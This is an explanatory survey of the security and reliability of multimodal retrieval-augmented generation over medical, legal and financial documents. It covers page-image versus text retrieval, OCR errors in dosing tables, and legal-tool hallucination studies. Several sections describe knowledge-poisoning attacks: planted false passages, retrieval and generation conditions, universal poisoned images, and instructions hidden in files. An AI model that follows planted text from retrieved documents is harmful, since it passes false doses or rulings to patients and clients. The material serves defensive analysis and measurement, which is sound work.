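# Security and robustness of multimodal retrieval-augmented generation in high-risk document applications

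## How document retrieval systems work and where they can be attacked

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to a language model, which uses it to answer a question. Multimodal RAG searches page images, tables, charts and photographs as well as running text, and the answer usually comes from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Hospitals, law firms, banks and public offices keep much of their knowledge in PDF files, and RAG lets their staff ask questions about those files in ordinary language. If the system retrieves the wrong page, or a page that somebody has tampered with, the answer may go unchecked into a prescription or a ruling. Such uses are high-risk in the everyday sense, though they may not all fall within the legal category of high-risk.

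The search step is needed because the collections are too large for a model to process at once. In *Scaling Beyond Context*, a survey of multimodal RAG for documents, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) estimated that each page image takes about 1,000 tokens (the units in which a model processes its input). At that rate, three public test collections of roughly 21,000 to 206,000 pages come to about 20 to 200 million tokens, while models typically accept at most 128,000 to 1 million. Even a few thousand pages of hospital guidelines would exceed that limit.

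### One question on two routes

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's system for the maximum daily dose of a drug in a patient with severe kidney disease, and the answer is in one table cell deep inside a PDF guideline. The system does most of its work before the doctor asks, in an offline phase where it prepares every page and stores it in an index, the searchable form of the knowledge base. In the online phase, it matches the question against that index.

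The text-extraction route prepares documents with a series of separate programs. A PDF parser extracts the characters stored in the file or, if the page is a scan, optical character recognition (OCR) reads them from the image. A layout model identifies titles, paragraphs, tables and figures. A chunking rule splits the text into passages, and some systems add a captioning model that describes each figure in words. An embedding model then converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to those of passages with similar meaning. The maximum dose can be lost at any of these steps. OCR may misread a digit, but a configuration choice can do more damage. *ColPali* (Faysse et al., 2024) tested a widely used extraction tool whose simplest set-up, following common practice, treats tables and figures as noise and drops them. In that set-up, later stages cannot recover the maximum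 dose because it never enters the knowledge base.

The page-image route skips all of this. The system renders each page as an image and passes it to an embedding model built from a VLM. When a page matches a question, the generator receives the same image and reads the dose directly from the table.

Faysse and colleagues compared the two routes on ViDoRe, a benchmark they released with their page-image retriever, ColPali. Its healthcare task has 1,000 pages of medical documents and 100 questions, which a commercial VLM wrote from the pages and human annotators filtered. The score below is nDCG@5, scaled to 100. It is higher when the right page ranks nearer the top of the first five results.

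| What the system searches | Healthcare | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text, tables and figures dropped | 84.6 | not reported |
| Extracted text, with OCR of tables and figures | 91.1 | 66.1 |
| Extracted text, with written captions of tables and figures | 91.3 | 67.0 |
| Page image, one embedding per page (BiPali) | 73.6 | 58.8 |
| Page image, one embedding per patch (ColPali) | 94.4 | 81.3 |

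The large average gain comes mainly from infographics, scientific figures and tables. On medical pages, ColPali beats the best text pipeline by only about three points, and the page-image system with a single embedding per page does worse than plain text extraction that discards the tables. So how the system compares the page image with the question matters at least as much as the image itself. The scores also don't measure whether a model then reads the right cell. By May 2025 ColPali had fallen to 37th on the ViDoRe leaderboard, though it was only 6.2% behind the top. *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation* (2025) notes that a family of later retrievers keeps ColPali's patch-based design.

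### The retrieval rule

Both routes pick pages by the same rule. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, write it for page images roughly as follows, with q for the query, K for the knowledge base, I for an item in it, E for the embedding model and S for a similarity score:

R(q, K) = the k items I in K with the highest S(E(q), E(I))

The retriever returns the k pages most similar to the query, where k is often between one and ten. Two properties of this rule matter for security. It ranks pages only by similarity, ignoring who wrote them, when they were written, and whether they are true. It also returns k pages even if none of them contains the answer, unless the designer adds a minimum score.

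With one embedding per page, S is usually the cosine similarity or dot product of two lists of numbers. ColPali instead stores many lists per page. It scales the page to 448 × 448 pixels, divides it into a 32 × 32 grid of patches, and stores a list of 128 numbers for each of the 1,024 patches, plus six more lists for a short fixed prompt, for a total of 257.5 KB per page. The query also gets one list per token. ColPali scores pages with MaxSim, a method from an earlier text retriever called ColBERT, which finds the best-matching patch for each query token and adds up the scores of those matches.

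MaxSim(q, page) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨qᵢ, pⱼ⟩

Here qᵢ is the embedding of the i-th query token, pⱼ is that of the j-th patch, and angle brackets denote the dot product. Suppose a query has two tokens, "maximum" and "dose", and a page has three patches. "Maximum" has similarities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 to the patches, and "dose" has 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8. The best matches are 0.9 and 0.8, so MaxSim is 1.7. If all six similarities on a second page are 0.45, as they might be for a page of general pharmacology, its MaxSim is 0.9. A system that averaged the tokens into one vector and the patches into another, then took the dot product, would score both pages 0.45. BiPali, the weak system in the table, averages its patches, and the resulting loss of detail is a plausible reason for its scores.

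With MaxSim, a planted page needs one well-matching patch for each word of the question, while the rest of the page can look like anything. *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks* (2025) nevertheless found that ColPali, which uses MaxSim, was generally less susceptible than a retriever with one vector per page, and attributed this to ColPali's more complex matching.

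Many systems search both page images and OCR text. Gao and colleagues describe two ways of combining the results. The first is a weighted score, λ times the image similarity plus (1 − λ) times the text similarity, where λ can depend on how well OCR worked on that page. The second merges the lists of pages found by each search. Merging helps when OCR has garbled a page, since the image can still match, but it also means a planted page only has to succeed in one of the two searches to be retrieved. Most systems retrieve whole pages, while some retrieve a single table or chart.

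Generation is the last step. The system puts the question, the k retrieved items and its standing instructions into one prompt, and the generator writes the answer from the whole prompt.

### Where documents come in, and who brings them

*A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Nouyep, Salva and Puys, 2026) divides the pipeline into 11 modules. Seven run in sequence, including document acquisition (M1), preprocessing (M2), vector indexing (M3), the retrieved passages (M5) and the model's prompt (M7). Two exist only in some systems. One indexes a knowledge graph, and the other encodes images, so a hospital that uses page images has the image encoder. The remaining two span the other modules. Conversational memory lets the system carry earlier exchanges forward, and agent orchestration lets it take actions.

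They then draw two trust boundaries. External documents cross the first at M1, where an attacker's file can enter and stay in storage. Retrieved passages cross the second on their way from M5 into the prompt at M7, where text that an outsider wrote appears next to the operator's instructions. The guideline retrieved for the doctor's question crosses both. Attackers have no direct access to preprocessing and vector indexing, which are behind the M1 boundary, but can still reach them with a file designed to be parsed or embedded in a particular way.

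The meta-model catalogues 38 attacks from 43 publications, 16 of which enter as documents at M1. Fourteen of those 16 are knowledge poisoning, which means adding or altering items so that the system gives wrong answers or none. The counts cover published research and don't measure how often anyone has tried these attacks. One person did the coding, and nobody has yet checked the model against a system in production. The model can filter its 41 risks by deployment, but 40 remain in the worked example of an online shop with image search and open ingestion.

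The filter sorts the source of documents into internal, authenticated and open, and marks four poisoning risks as less likely when the source is internal. This setting needs care because outsiders may have written files that are stored internally. A hospital's own store contains product leaflets from drug suppliers and letters that patients brought with them. A law firm indexes the documents an opposing litigant discloses, often thousands of pages, because no one has time to read them all. Employees with upload rights can also alter a guideline directly. Where a crawler fills the knowledge base from the web, the author of a page needs no connection with the organisation. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

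Research papers classify these attackers by what they know. White-box attackers know the models and can compute gradients through them to find which small change to a text or picture raises its score. Black-box attackers cannot. Papers define these terms differently. In Zou and colleagues' white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's parameters but no access to the model that writes the answer. In their black-box setting, the attacker cannot even query either model. Shereen and colleagues' white-box attackers have both the embedding model and the VLM. That is a strong assumption, but it is more realistic than it sounds, because many good retrievers are free to download and an insider can often find out which one the organisation runs. A supplier or patient is more likely to know neither model, but they may well know the question, since any drug company can guess that somebody will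 ask for the maximum dose of its product.

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks and defences, groups attacks by whether they target accuracy, privacy or fairness. Attacks on fairness try to bias answers about a demographic group. An attack on accuracy can be narrow and therefore hard to notice, such as one that produces a false maximum dose for one drug but leaves all other answers correct. It can also try to make the whole system useless, as in the universal attack that Shereen and colleagues describe, where one planted image is meant to be retrieved for every query. Attackers can often expose confidential pages without planting a document, by asking questions and studying the replies.

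### The two conditions of a poisoning attack

Zou and colleagues set out the terms that researchers still use to describe poisoning. Their study, later published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, covers only text, and they describe their attack as the first poisoning attack on a RAG knowledge base. A planted text must meet two conditions. The retriever must return it for the target question (the retrieval condition), and once in the prompt, it must cause the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

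The conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question matches it perfectly but gives the model no information. Each planted text therefore has two parts. A language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, writes a short false passage of about 30 words and tries again if the passage alone does not produce the target answer, which took one to three attempts on average. A black-box attacker puts the target question in front of this passage so that the text closely matches the question. A white-box attacker can instead use gradients to adjust the front part and increase the similarity further.

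The test used three public question-answering collections: Natural Questions (2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). For each collection, the researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers, used GPT-4 to generate a wrong answer to each question, and planted five texts per question. The retriever returned five texts (k = 5), and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answer. The black-box attack produced the attacker's answer for 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO.

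The comparison attacks show that an attack's success depends on more than how often its planted texts are retrieved. On Natural Questions, an attack that planted only the question had its texts retrieved every time but worked on 3% of questions. When the attack planted only the false passage, with no attempt to help retrieval, the planted texts made up just under half of those retrieved, yet the attack worked on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, it worked on all 100 questions. This last result may be the most worrying for a hospital, because the attacker only wrote a relevant, confident and false paragraph.

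The two conditions for the attack carry over to document retrieval, but the headline success rates may not. They were measured with five planted texts and five retrieval places, so the model saw almost nothing except forgeries. Success fell when k, the number of texts retrieved, rose above five and genuine texts came back in. It also fell with more elaborate systems. Self-RAG, where the model decides when to use retrieved text and criticises its own draft, reduced it to between 73% and 87%, and CRAG, which grades the retrieved texts first, to 74–78%. An agent that searches in several steps reduced it to 72%, 58% and 52%. The attacker knew the exact wording of the question, although rewording it still left success rates of 87%, 93% and 79%. The models tested are several generations old, and the questions ask for encyclopedia facts. A dosing table in a guideline that states the maximum in three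 places is a different target, and an attacker cannot simply paste the question in front of a page image without a reader noticing. Shereen and colleagues adopt the same two conditions unchanged for page images, with a single planted image in place of five texts.

### What an attack success rate measures

The term "attack success rate" is used for three different measures. The retrieval rate is the share of targeted queries for which the planted item is among the top k results. The generation rate is the share for which the model gives the attacker's answer when the planted item is included in its input. The end-to-end rate is the share for which both happen in the running system.

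Multiplying the retrieval rate by the generation rate gives the end-to-end rate only if the generation rate counts just those queries for which the retriever returned the planted item. For example, if an attacker targets 100 questions, the retriever returns the planted page for 60, and the model repeats the false dose in 45 of those 60, the retrieval and generation rates are 60% and 75%. Their product is 45%, the true end-to-end rate. If the tester instead places the page in the prompt by hand for all 100 questions and the false dose appears in 85 answers, the product is 51%. This is not a valid end-to-end rate, because the 40 questions on which retrieval failed may be easier to corrupt, and a page placed by hand may face no competition from genuine pages.

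Shereen and colleagues report such a forced setting, with the malicious image as the only page in the context, which is a sound way to study the generator in isolation. Their generation score is an average similarity between the model's reply and the attacker's text, so a value of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the answers were wrong. Retrieval scores also need careful reading. *ToxicRAG* (2026) counts a hit when any planted document is retrieved, including one written for a different question, and labels the measure accordingly.

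Studies can also misjudge whether an attack succeeded. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the target answer as a string, so a reply that mentioned the false answer only to reject it would also count. When they read the replies themselves, the success rates were mostly somewhat lower, such as 92% instead of 97% for GPT-4 in the black-box test on Natural Questions. Some wrong answers may also be the system's ordinary errors, since it answered only 70% to 83% of the target questions correctly without any attack. To avoid crediting the attacker with such errors, *ToxicRAG* counts an attack as successful only if a language model judges that the answer adopts the false claim and that the answer before poisoning did not.

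An attack that fails to produce a false answer may still do harm if it stops the system from answering. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (2026) sorts replies to queries with poisoned evidence into manipulated answers, correct answers and abstentions (refusals to answer). A doctor is better off getting no answer about a dose than a wrong one, but an attacker who wanted to put the system out of service has succeeded. A success rate that counts only false answers would record that attack as a failure.

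Measuring only the increase in false answers due to poisoning can make a defence look better than it is. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) proposes four matched measurements, with clean and with poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defence, because a defence can prevent the false answer on some questions and cause it on others. In a hypothetical example, a system without the defence gives a false dose in 5 of 100 answers from clean pages and in 60 of 100 from poisoned ones. With the defence, the numbers are 25 and 60. The increase due to poisoning falls from 55 to 35, but the system gives the false dose as often as before from poisoned pages and five times as often from clean ones.

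## Errors in reading pages, tables and charts

A parser can introduce a false dose into the knowledge base from a genuine guideline, without any tampering, by dropping a decimal point or moving a number one column to the left. A table with a value under the wrong heading still looks well formed. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) notes that systems that read only the parsed text cannot correct such mistakes.

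### A dosing table before and after extraction

Suppose a drug guideline has a table of doses by kidney function. The starting dose of 5 mg is in a single cell that spans the first two rows. A dagger next to the last figure points to a footnote: "Do not give to patients on dialysis."

| Kidney function | Starting dose on the page | Maximum daily dose on the page | Starting dose as extracted | Maximum daily dose as extracted |
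|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5 mg | 20 mg | 5 mg | 20 mg |
| Moderately reduced | 5 mg | 10 mg | 10 mg | (empty) |
| Severely reduced | 1 mg | 2.5 mg† | 1 mg | 25 mg |

The OCR program missed the decimal point in 2.5. The parser wrote the 5 mg shared by the rows only once, so the second row's maximum moved into the starting-dose column. The chunking rule then put the footnote in a separate passage, and the dagger disappeared.

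A doctor who asks for the maximum daily dose in severe kidney disease now gets 25 mg, ten times the printed limit. The retriever still finds the passage easily because the headings and row labels are intact. A colleague who asks for the starting dose in moderate kidney disease gets 10 mg, twice the right amount. Neither is likely to see the dialysis warning, since the passage that contains it no longer mentions the drug. The doctor sees only the answer and not the extracted table, where someone might notice that the sickest patients can take more than healthy ones.

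### How meaning disappears

Current parsers misread some figures. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?*, a 2026 benchmark paper, describes a shipping document on which the parser GLM-OCR changed a total of USD 426,370 to USD 420,370, while copying the amount in words correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general VLM, read revenue growth of +11% as 112% on an unevenly lit dashboard. Dropping a mark as small as a minus sign, or the brackets that accountants often use instead, turns a loss into a profit even when every digit is correct.

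Other errors leave the text intact but lose the relations between its parts. A parser that reads straight across a two-column page can attach a warning about one drug to the dose of another. A chart may enter the knowledge base only as its caption, such as "Blood concentration by dose group", without the plotted values.

OCR can also lose meaning carried by formatting. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian et al., 2026) describes a contract in which someone had struck out "ninety (90)" days and a penalty of $5,000, leaving 60 days and $2,000 a day. The OCR program copied every character but not the lines through them, so the text read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days". The model could not determine which terms applied and attributed the conflicting terms to drafting errors in the contract.

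Page images keep struck-out lines and columns, but they can lose small print. At ColPali's resolution of 448 × 448 pixels, one pixel covers about 0.66 mm of the height of an A4 page, so a lower-case letter in an 8-point footnote is about two pixels tall and a decimal point is smaller than one pixel. The retriever may still find the right page, since larger text and layout also help, but the generator needs a sharper copy to read the digits. Text extraction has a similar problem with very large scans, which models have to shrink because of memory limits, according to Sun and colleagues.

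### How much accuracy is lost at each stage

*OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is an early study that measured how extraction errors affect answers. Its benchmark, OHRBench, has 8,561 pages from textbooks, legal documents, financial reports, newspapers, manuals, academic papers and administrative files. GPT-4o wrote the 8,498 questions from transcriptions that human annotators had corrected. The researchers then replaced these transcriptions with the output of six OCR systems.

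They tested each stage separately. For retrieval, they measured how much of the evidence appeared in the top two passages. For generation, they gave the model the right page and scored the overlap in words between its answer and the reference answer. The overall test ran both stages together. The best OCR system, the VLM Qwen2.5-VL-72B, lowered the retrieval score from 70.0 to 59.2, the generation score from 43.9 to 37.5 and the overall score from 36.1 to 31.1. The overall loss is about 14%, but it varies greatly with where the answer is on the page:

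| Where the answer is | Clean transcription | MinerU (series of programs) | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running text | 45.0 | 41.4 | 40.6 |
| Table | 34.6 | 28.5 | 31.1 |
| Chart | 32.9 | 9.3 | 19.0 |
| Paragraphs that must be joined | 18.7 | 17.8 | 8.8 |

Reading errors affect charts most. MinerU could not parse them, and its retrieval score for chart questions was 16.5, compared with 70.3 for clean text. Its fixed rules for reading order, however, worked almost as well as clean text, while the VLM often failed to join paragraphs correctly.

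Zhang and colleagues also added errors to the clean text in controlled amounts. Severe content errors cut performance by nearly half for most retrievers and models. Formatting differences, such as stray layout commands, reduced performance by at most 12.7% in retrieval and 9.1% in generation, mainly on questions about tables, formulas and charts. The model did worse with tables in Markdown, a simple text format, than with tables in HTML or LaTeX because Markdown cannot merge cells, which is why the 10 mg shifted sideways in the example above.

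The absolute scores are weak evidence about current systems, since the models that wrote the answers had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and reached just 36.1 even with perfect text. Parsers have also improved. *AgenticOCR* (2026) describes the parsing of full documents as largely solved, and Sun and colleagues found that three of the ten parsers they examined score above 90% on OmniDocBench, a widely used parsing test. But on their own benchmark, InduOCRBench, the score of the best parser, PaddleOCR-VL, fell from 92.9% to 78.2%, and HunyuanOCR's score for tables fell from 91.8% to 52.5%.

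These results conflict less than they seem to, because Sun and colleagues selected for difficulty. They began with 10,000 documents from industry, most of them simple in structure, and chose 570 to represent 11 difficult types. Systems may well read average pages reliably, but hospitals and law firms also receive difficult ones.

They also measured where the damage occurs, by comparing PaddleOCR-VL's output with a clean transcription in the same RAG system. The table gives the change in percentage points:

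| Document type | Evidence retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Very long or very wide pages | about −22 | −20 to −22 |
| Several columns | −19.6 | −32.0 |
| Tables that continue on another page | −11.1 | −22.0 |
| Formatting that carries meaning | −10.6 | −41.2 |

On very long and wide pages, the system mostly fails because it doesn't find the evidence. Where formatting carries meaning, it usually finds the right passage but answers wrongly, which is harder to detect. Changing the retriever or the chunking method didn't change this pattern.

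Models could often compensate for damaged characters if the layout survived. Across the parsers, pages with watermarks had an extraction score of 80.5%, yet the system answered 90.2% of questions about them correctly. Models can compensate when the surrounding text makes a damaged word obvious, but they have much less context for recovering a maximum dose that appears only once, in one cell.

### Text, page images or both

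*UniDoc-Bench* (Peng, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared the routes on the same 70,000 pages from eight fields, including healthcare, law and finance. Language models drafted 1,600 questions, and human annotators checked and revised them. Each system retrieved ten items, and GPT-4.1 wrote the answers. The scores below measure completeness, the percentage of facts in the reference answer that a language model judged to be in the reply. "Separate searches" combines the results of a text search and an image search, while "joint search" uses one embedding model for both.

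| What the question needs | Page images | Extracted text | Separate searches | Joint search (GME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 58.8 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 77.1 |
| A figure | 48.6 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 46.2 |
| Text and a figure | 50.2 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |
| A table | 61.0 | 63.3 | 68.3 | 74.2 |
| All questions | 52.7 | 61.9 | 65.4 | 63.9 |

In the first two columns, the average of the four published scores is about two points higher than the published total, so small differences between columns mean little. The text route also passes any figures and tables linked to a retrieved passage to the model as images, which makes it stronger than its name suggests.

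For questions about figures, searching page images found the evidence more often than searching text, with a recall@10 (the share of relevant pages among the first ten results) of 87.8% against 72.4%, but the answers were less complete. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-4.1 works better with text and separate figures than with whole pages, and because the image search returns too many irrelevant pages. Reading the figures is also difficult. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model they tested, scored only 75.6 on figure questions even with exactly the right evidence, compared with 92.3 on text questions.

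A newer comparison favours page images more. *ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026), the third edition of ColPali's benchmark, used 26,000 pages in ten collections and 3,099 human-verified questions. The retriever Jina-v4, which can search either form of a page, scored 57.6 on page images and 50.4 on extracted text (nDCG@10, scaled to 100). With a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, text rose to 63.6 and page images only to 57.8. Text and page images were reranked by different products, so this reversal may reflect the quality of the rerankers more than any advantage of text.

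Loison and colleagues then gave Gemini 3 Pro the correct pages, to test reading separately from search. It answered 72.6% of questions correctly from page images, 70.6% from text and 70.7% from both. On the pharmaceutical documents it scored 76.1% from images and 71.4% from text, but it did slightly better with text on the human-resources documents. When the system had to find the pages itself, it scored 64.5% with images, 64.9% with text and 65.7% with both. The combined setup used up to ten items, five from each search.

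Page images scored nine points below the text route in *UniDoc-Bench*, but the gap is almost gone in *ViDoRe V3*. Newer models probably explain part of the change, and the text route in *ViDoRe V3* received no linked figures. Both studies find a small overall gain from combining the routes, though one route alone can do better on some kinds of content.

*Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval on 4,196 documents from the US Department of Energy, ranging from clean digital files to almost illegible scans. Searching text from a strong OCR model put the right document among the first five results for 64% of questions on clean files and 59% on the worst scans. Searching page images did so for 41% and 31%. However, the OCR model had 90 billion parameters and the page-image retriever only 7 billion. The choice of OCR system also mattered about as much as the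 choice between text and page images. With Nougat, a weaker OCR system, text search scored 30% on both the cleanest and the worst documents, below page-image search in each case.

For running text, good text extraction is usually safer than page images. It also works for tables if the parser keeps rows and columns together. Page images are better for finding charts and diagrams, and they preserve crossed-out text, but the model may still need a sharp crop of a figure to read a value from it.

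### Why nobody notices

Suppose a program checks the doctor's answer for groundedness, which means whether the retrieved material supports each claim. The answer passes because both it and the retrieved passage contain 25 mg. The check could catch a model that misreports a correctly extracted passage, but here the model copied the passage accurately and the error occurred earlier, during extraction. Only a comparison with the original page would reveal it. A parser can also extract text that no reader can see, and attackers use this to hide instructions in files.

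Ordinary quality scores for parsers do little to reveal critical errors, because one wrong digit on a page of 3,000 characters leaves 99.97% of the characters correct. Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore designed the scores in *ParseBench-2* to fall by at least ten points out of 100 for any critical error, such as a changed amount, however long the page is. They tested the scoring rules by making one change at a time to correct output. In one test, they inserted a decimal point into a table cell, for example changing 35 to 3.5. An early version of their rules took off the required ten points in only 56% of the 45 tables, and a revision raised this to 98%. For critical errors in formatting, the metric from the previous edition met the target in 5% of cases and the new one in 96%.

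The researchers chose which errors count as critical, so a hospital would need to make its own list. The best document parser they tested scored 90.1 overall, and the best general vision model scored 85.7. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, which sells a parser, so an independent test should confirm that ranking before anyone relies on it.

When a system reads page images, there is no extracted text to inspect, so a reviewer has to find the right cell on the page. The system could help by drawing a box around its evidence, but Loison and colleagues found that current models do this badly. Boxes that human annotators drew for the same question had an overlap score of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two models they tested, Qwen3-VL-30B and Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.09 and 0.07 against the human boxes.

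## Wrong answers from genuine documents

The doctor can get a wrong answer even if the parser copies the dosing table perfectly, with 2.5 mg in the right cell and the dialysis warning still attached. The retriever may miss the page or return an edition that the hospital replaced last year. Two guidelines may disagree, the evidence may be incomplete, or the model may answer from its training instead of the documents. Even a correct answer may cite a page that doesn't support it, so the doctor can't use the citation to check the answer.

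### How errors add up

A system can fail on about one question in five even when each stage succeeds at least 90% of the time. For example, it might read the relevant page correctly for 97% of questions, retrieve it for 90% and answer correctly from it for 92%. If the stages fail independently, all three succeed for 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 80% of questions.

The stages probably do not fail independently, because one difficult page can cause errors at every stage. A dense chart, for example, is hard to parse, find and read. The table below splits 100 questions into 80 about plain pages and 20 about difficult ones. The rates are invented, but they average to the same 97%, 90% and 92%.

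| Questions | Reading | Retrieval | Answering | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 about plain pages | 99% | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| 20 about difficult pages | 89% | 70% | 76% | 47% |
| All 100 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 82% |

The overall result rises only from 80% to 82%, but on difficult pages the system fails more often than it succeeds. If those pages hold the dosing tables, the average is not reassuring. With these three rates, the overall figure could range from 79%, if no question failed at more than one stage, to 90%, if all failures at the other stages fell on questions where retrieval had also failed.

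As with attack success rates, the stage rates can be multiplied without assuming independence if each rate counts only the questions that passed the earlier stages. Some answers are also right even though a stage failed, because the model learned the fact in training or produced it by chance. The doctor cannot tell those answers from wrong ones by looking at the retrieved pages.

### Commercial legal tools in 2024

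Some of the best evidence on finished products comes from law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools whose makers advertised retrieval as a cure for invented content. The researchers registered their 202 questions in advance, so they could not select questions after seeing the tools' answers. Eighty were general research questions, some from bar exams; 70 concerned law that had changed or that differs between courts; 22 contained a false premise; and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

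The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main claims. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85.4% of a sample of 48 answers.

Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about one in six. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often but left 62% of its answers incomplete, so it was accurate on only about 20%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on a third. Its answers were the longest, averaging 350 words, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

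The tools showed which documents they had retrieved, so the researchers could compare the documents with the answers and infer what went wrong. The table shows the share of each tool's hallucinations that each cause contributed to. A hallucination could have several causes.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
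| The source did not apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned wrongly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Better search would therefore have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, which often found useful documents and then misinterpreted them. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) concluded instead that retrieval failures cause most hallucinations in legal RAG systems. The share of errors caused by retrieval may differ between systems. Magesh and colleagues could also see only the retrieved documents, not the passages that reached the model, so some errors they attributed to reasoning may have begun as retrieval errors.

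The questions were deliberately hard, so the error rates don't estimate how often lawyers encountered errors in daily work. The rates also apply only to the products as they were in spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the tests.

### Missing, outdated and conflicting pages

Retrievers look for similar wording or meaning, which can lead to the wrong sources for legal questions. When Magesh and colleagues asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. They also asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the answer depended on negligence law. A good search would have required identifying that legal issue first.

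A larger, newer test, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), shows that legal research tools can miss relevant law or report law that doesn't exist. It asked 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in US states and compared the answers with a survey by government attorneys. Lexis+ AI was right on 64% and Westlaw's survey tool on 58%; always answering "yes" would have scored 50%. Lexis+ AI found only 29% of the provisions in the attorneys' survey. Westlaw's tool found 91% but also reported 596 provisions that the survey did not contain.

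STARA, a research tool that keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references, scored 83%. This rose to 92% after the researchers found that 135 of its apparent errors were real provisions that the attorneys had missed. The comparison favours STARA in some ways. Some of the researchers had helped build it, only STARA received this full correction, and Westlaw limits queries to 300 characters, so they had to cut the background they gave it. However, Lexis+ AI accepted the full background and did little better than Westlaw. Lexis+ AI also changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

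Some answers were not in the collection. STARA searched only statutes, but Utah, Oregon and Nevada set their rules on part-time work in regulations or policy documents. A hospital's retrieval system has the same gap if it indexes national guidelines but not the local protocol that overrides them.

Outdated pages are harder to spot because they do contain an answer. An old guideline may match a doctor's question as well as its replacement does, since most of the wording is the same and similarity scores don't account for dates. Deleting old files helps, but current files can also contain old rules. Michigan's code still includes a benefit formula for claims from before October 2000. STARA presented it as the state's method, even though the text it quoted included the date. The question contributed to the error because it did not specify whether expired rules counted.

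When sources conflict, the system has to give more weight to the one with more authority. In the Stanford study, Lexis+ AI answered that a federal appeals court had not settled a question about family leave. The court's latest controlling decision had settled it, but the answer cited that decision alongside older lower-court rulings as if they carried equal weight. A ward leaflet could undermine a national guideline in the same way, and an attacker can plant a page to create such a conflict.

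### Answering without enough evidence

When an answer is wrong, the people running the system need to know whether the retrieved pages were inadequate or the model misused good ones. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) separates the two with a definition that can be applied without knowing the correct answer. A question Q and its retrieved material C have sufficient context if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C.

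If the question is which country Ali lives in, a text stating only that he lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille. Similarly, a page that gives the maximum dose only for patients with healthy kidneys is relevant to the doctor's question but insufficient. Contradictory pages are also insufficient unless they contain something that resolves the contradiction. However, the definition does not require the material to be true, so a superseded guideline with a clear dose counts as sufficient.

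The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each case had sufficient context, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then tested several models on 452 questions about current facts and 500 questions from each of two datasets that often require combining several texts. In one of these datasets, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient context.

Better retrieval alone would not have fixed the errors, because models also gave wrong answers when the context was sufficient, usually more often than they abstained. Retrieval also made them less willing to abstain:

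| Model | Abstained without retrieval | Abstained with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this is good, because a model should answer when it finds the answer, and the share of correct answers rose. But when the context was insufficient, models still often answered wrongly instead of abstaining. The researchers suggest that having any context at all makes a model more confident.

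Refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient would discard many good answers. The leading models were right on 35–62% of such questions, through prior knowledge, guesses or fragments that filled a gap in what they knew. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of its confidence to predict which answers were wrong, and withheld those most likely to be. Among the questions still answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma. It made no difference for Gemma on the hardest set, where the model got few questions right to begin with. The operator chooses how likely an error must be before an answer is withheld, and a hospital might accept many more refusals than a shop.

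Training models on examples with the answer "I don't know" worked less well, because the models still gave wrong answers more often than they refused. All these tests used 2024 models and text rather than page images, so the percentages don't carry over to a current model reading scanned guidelines. *CMRAG* (2025) reports a related problem with visual documents, where retrieving too much material can hurt performance on questions the documents don't answer.

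### Memory, retrieved text and citations

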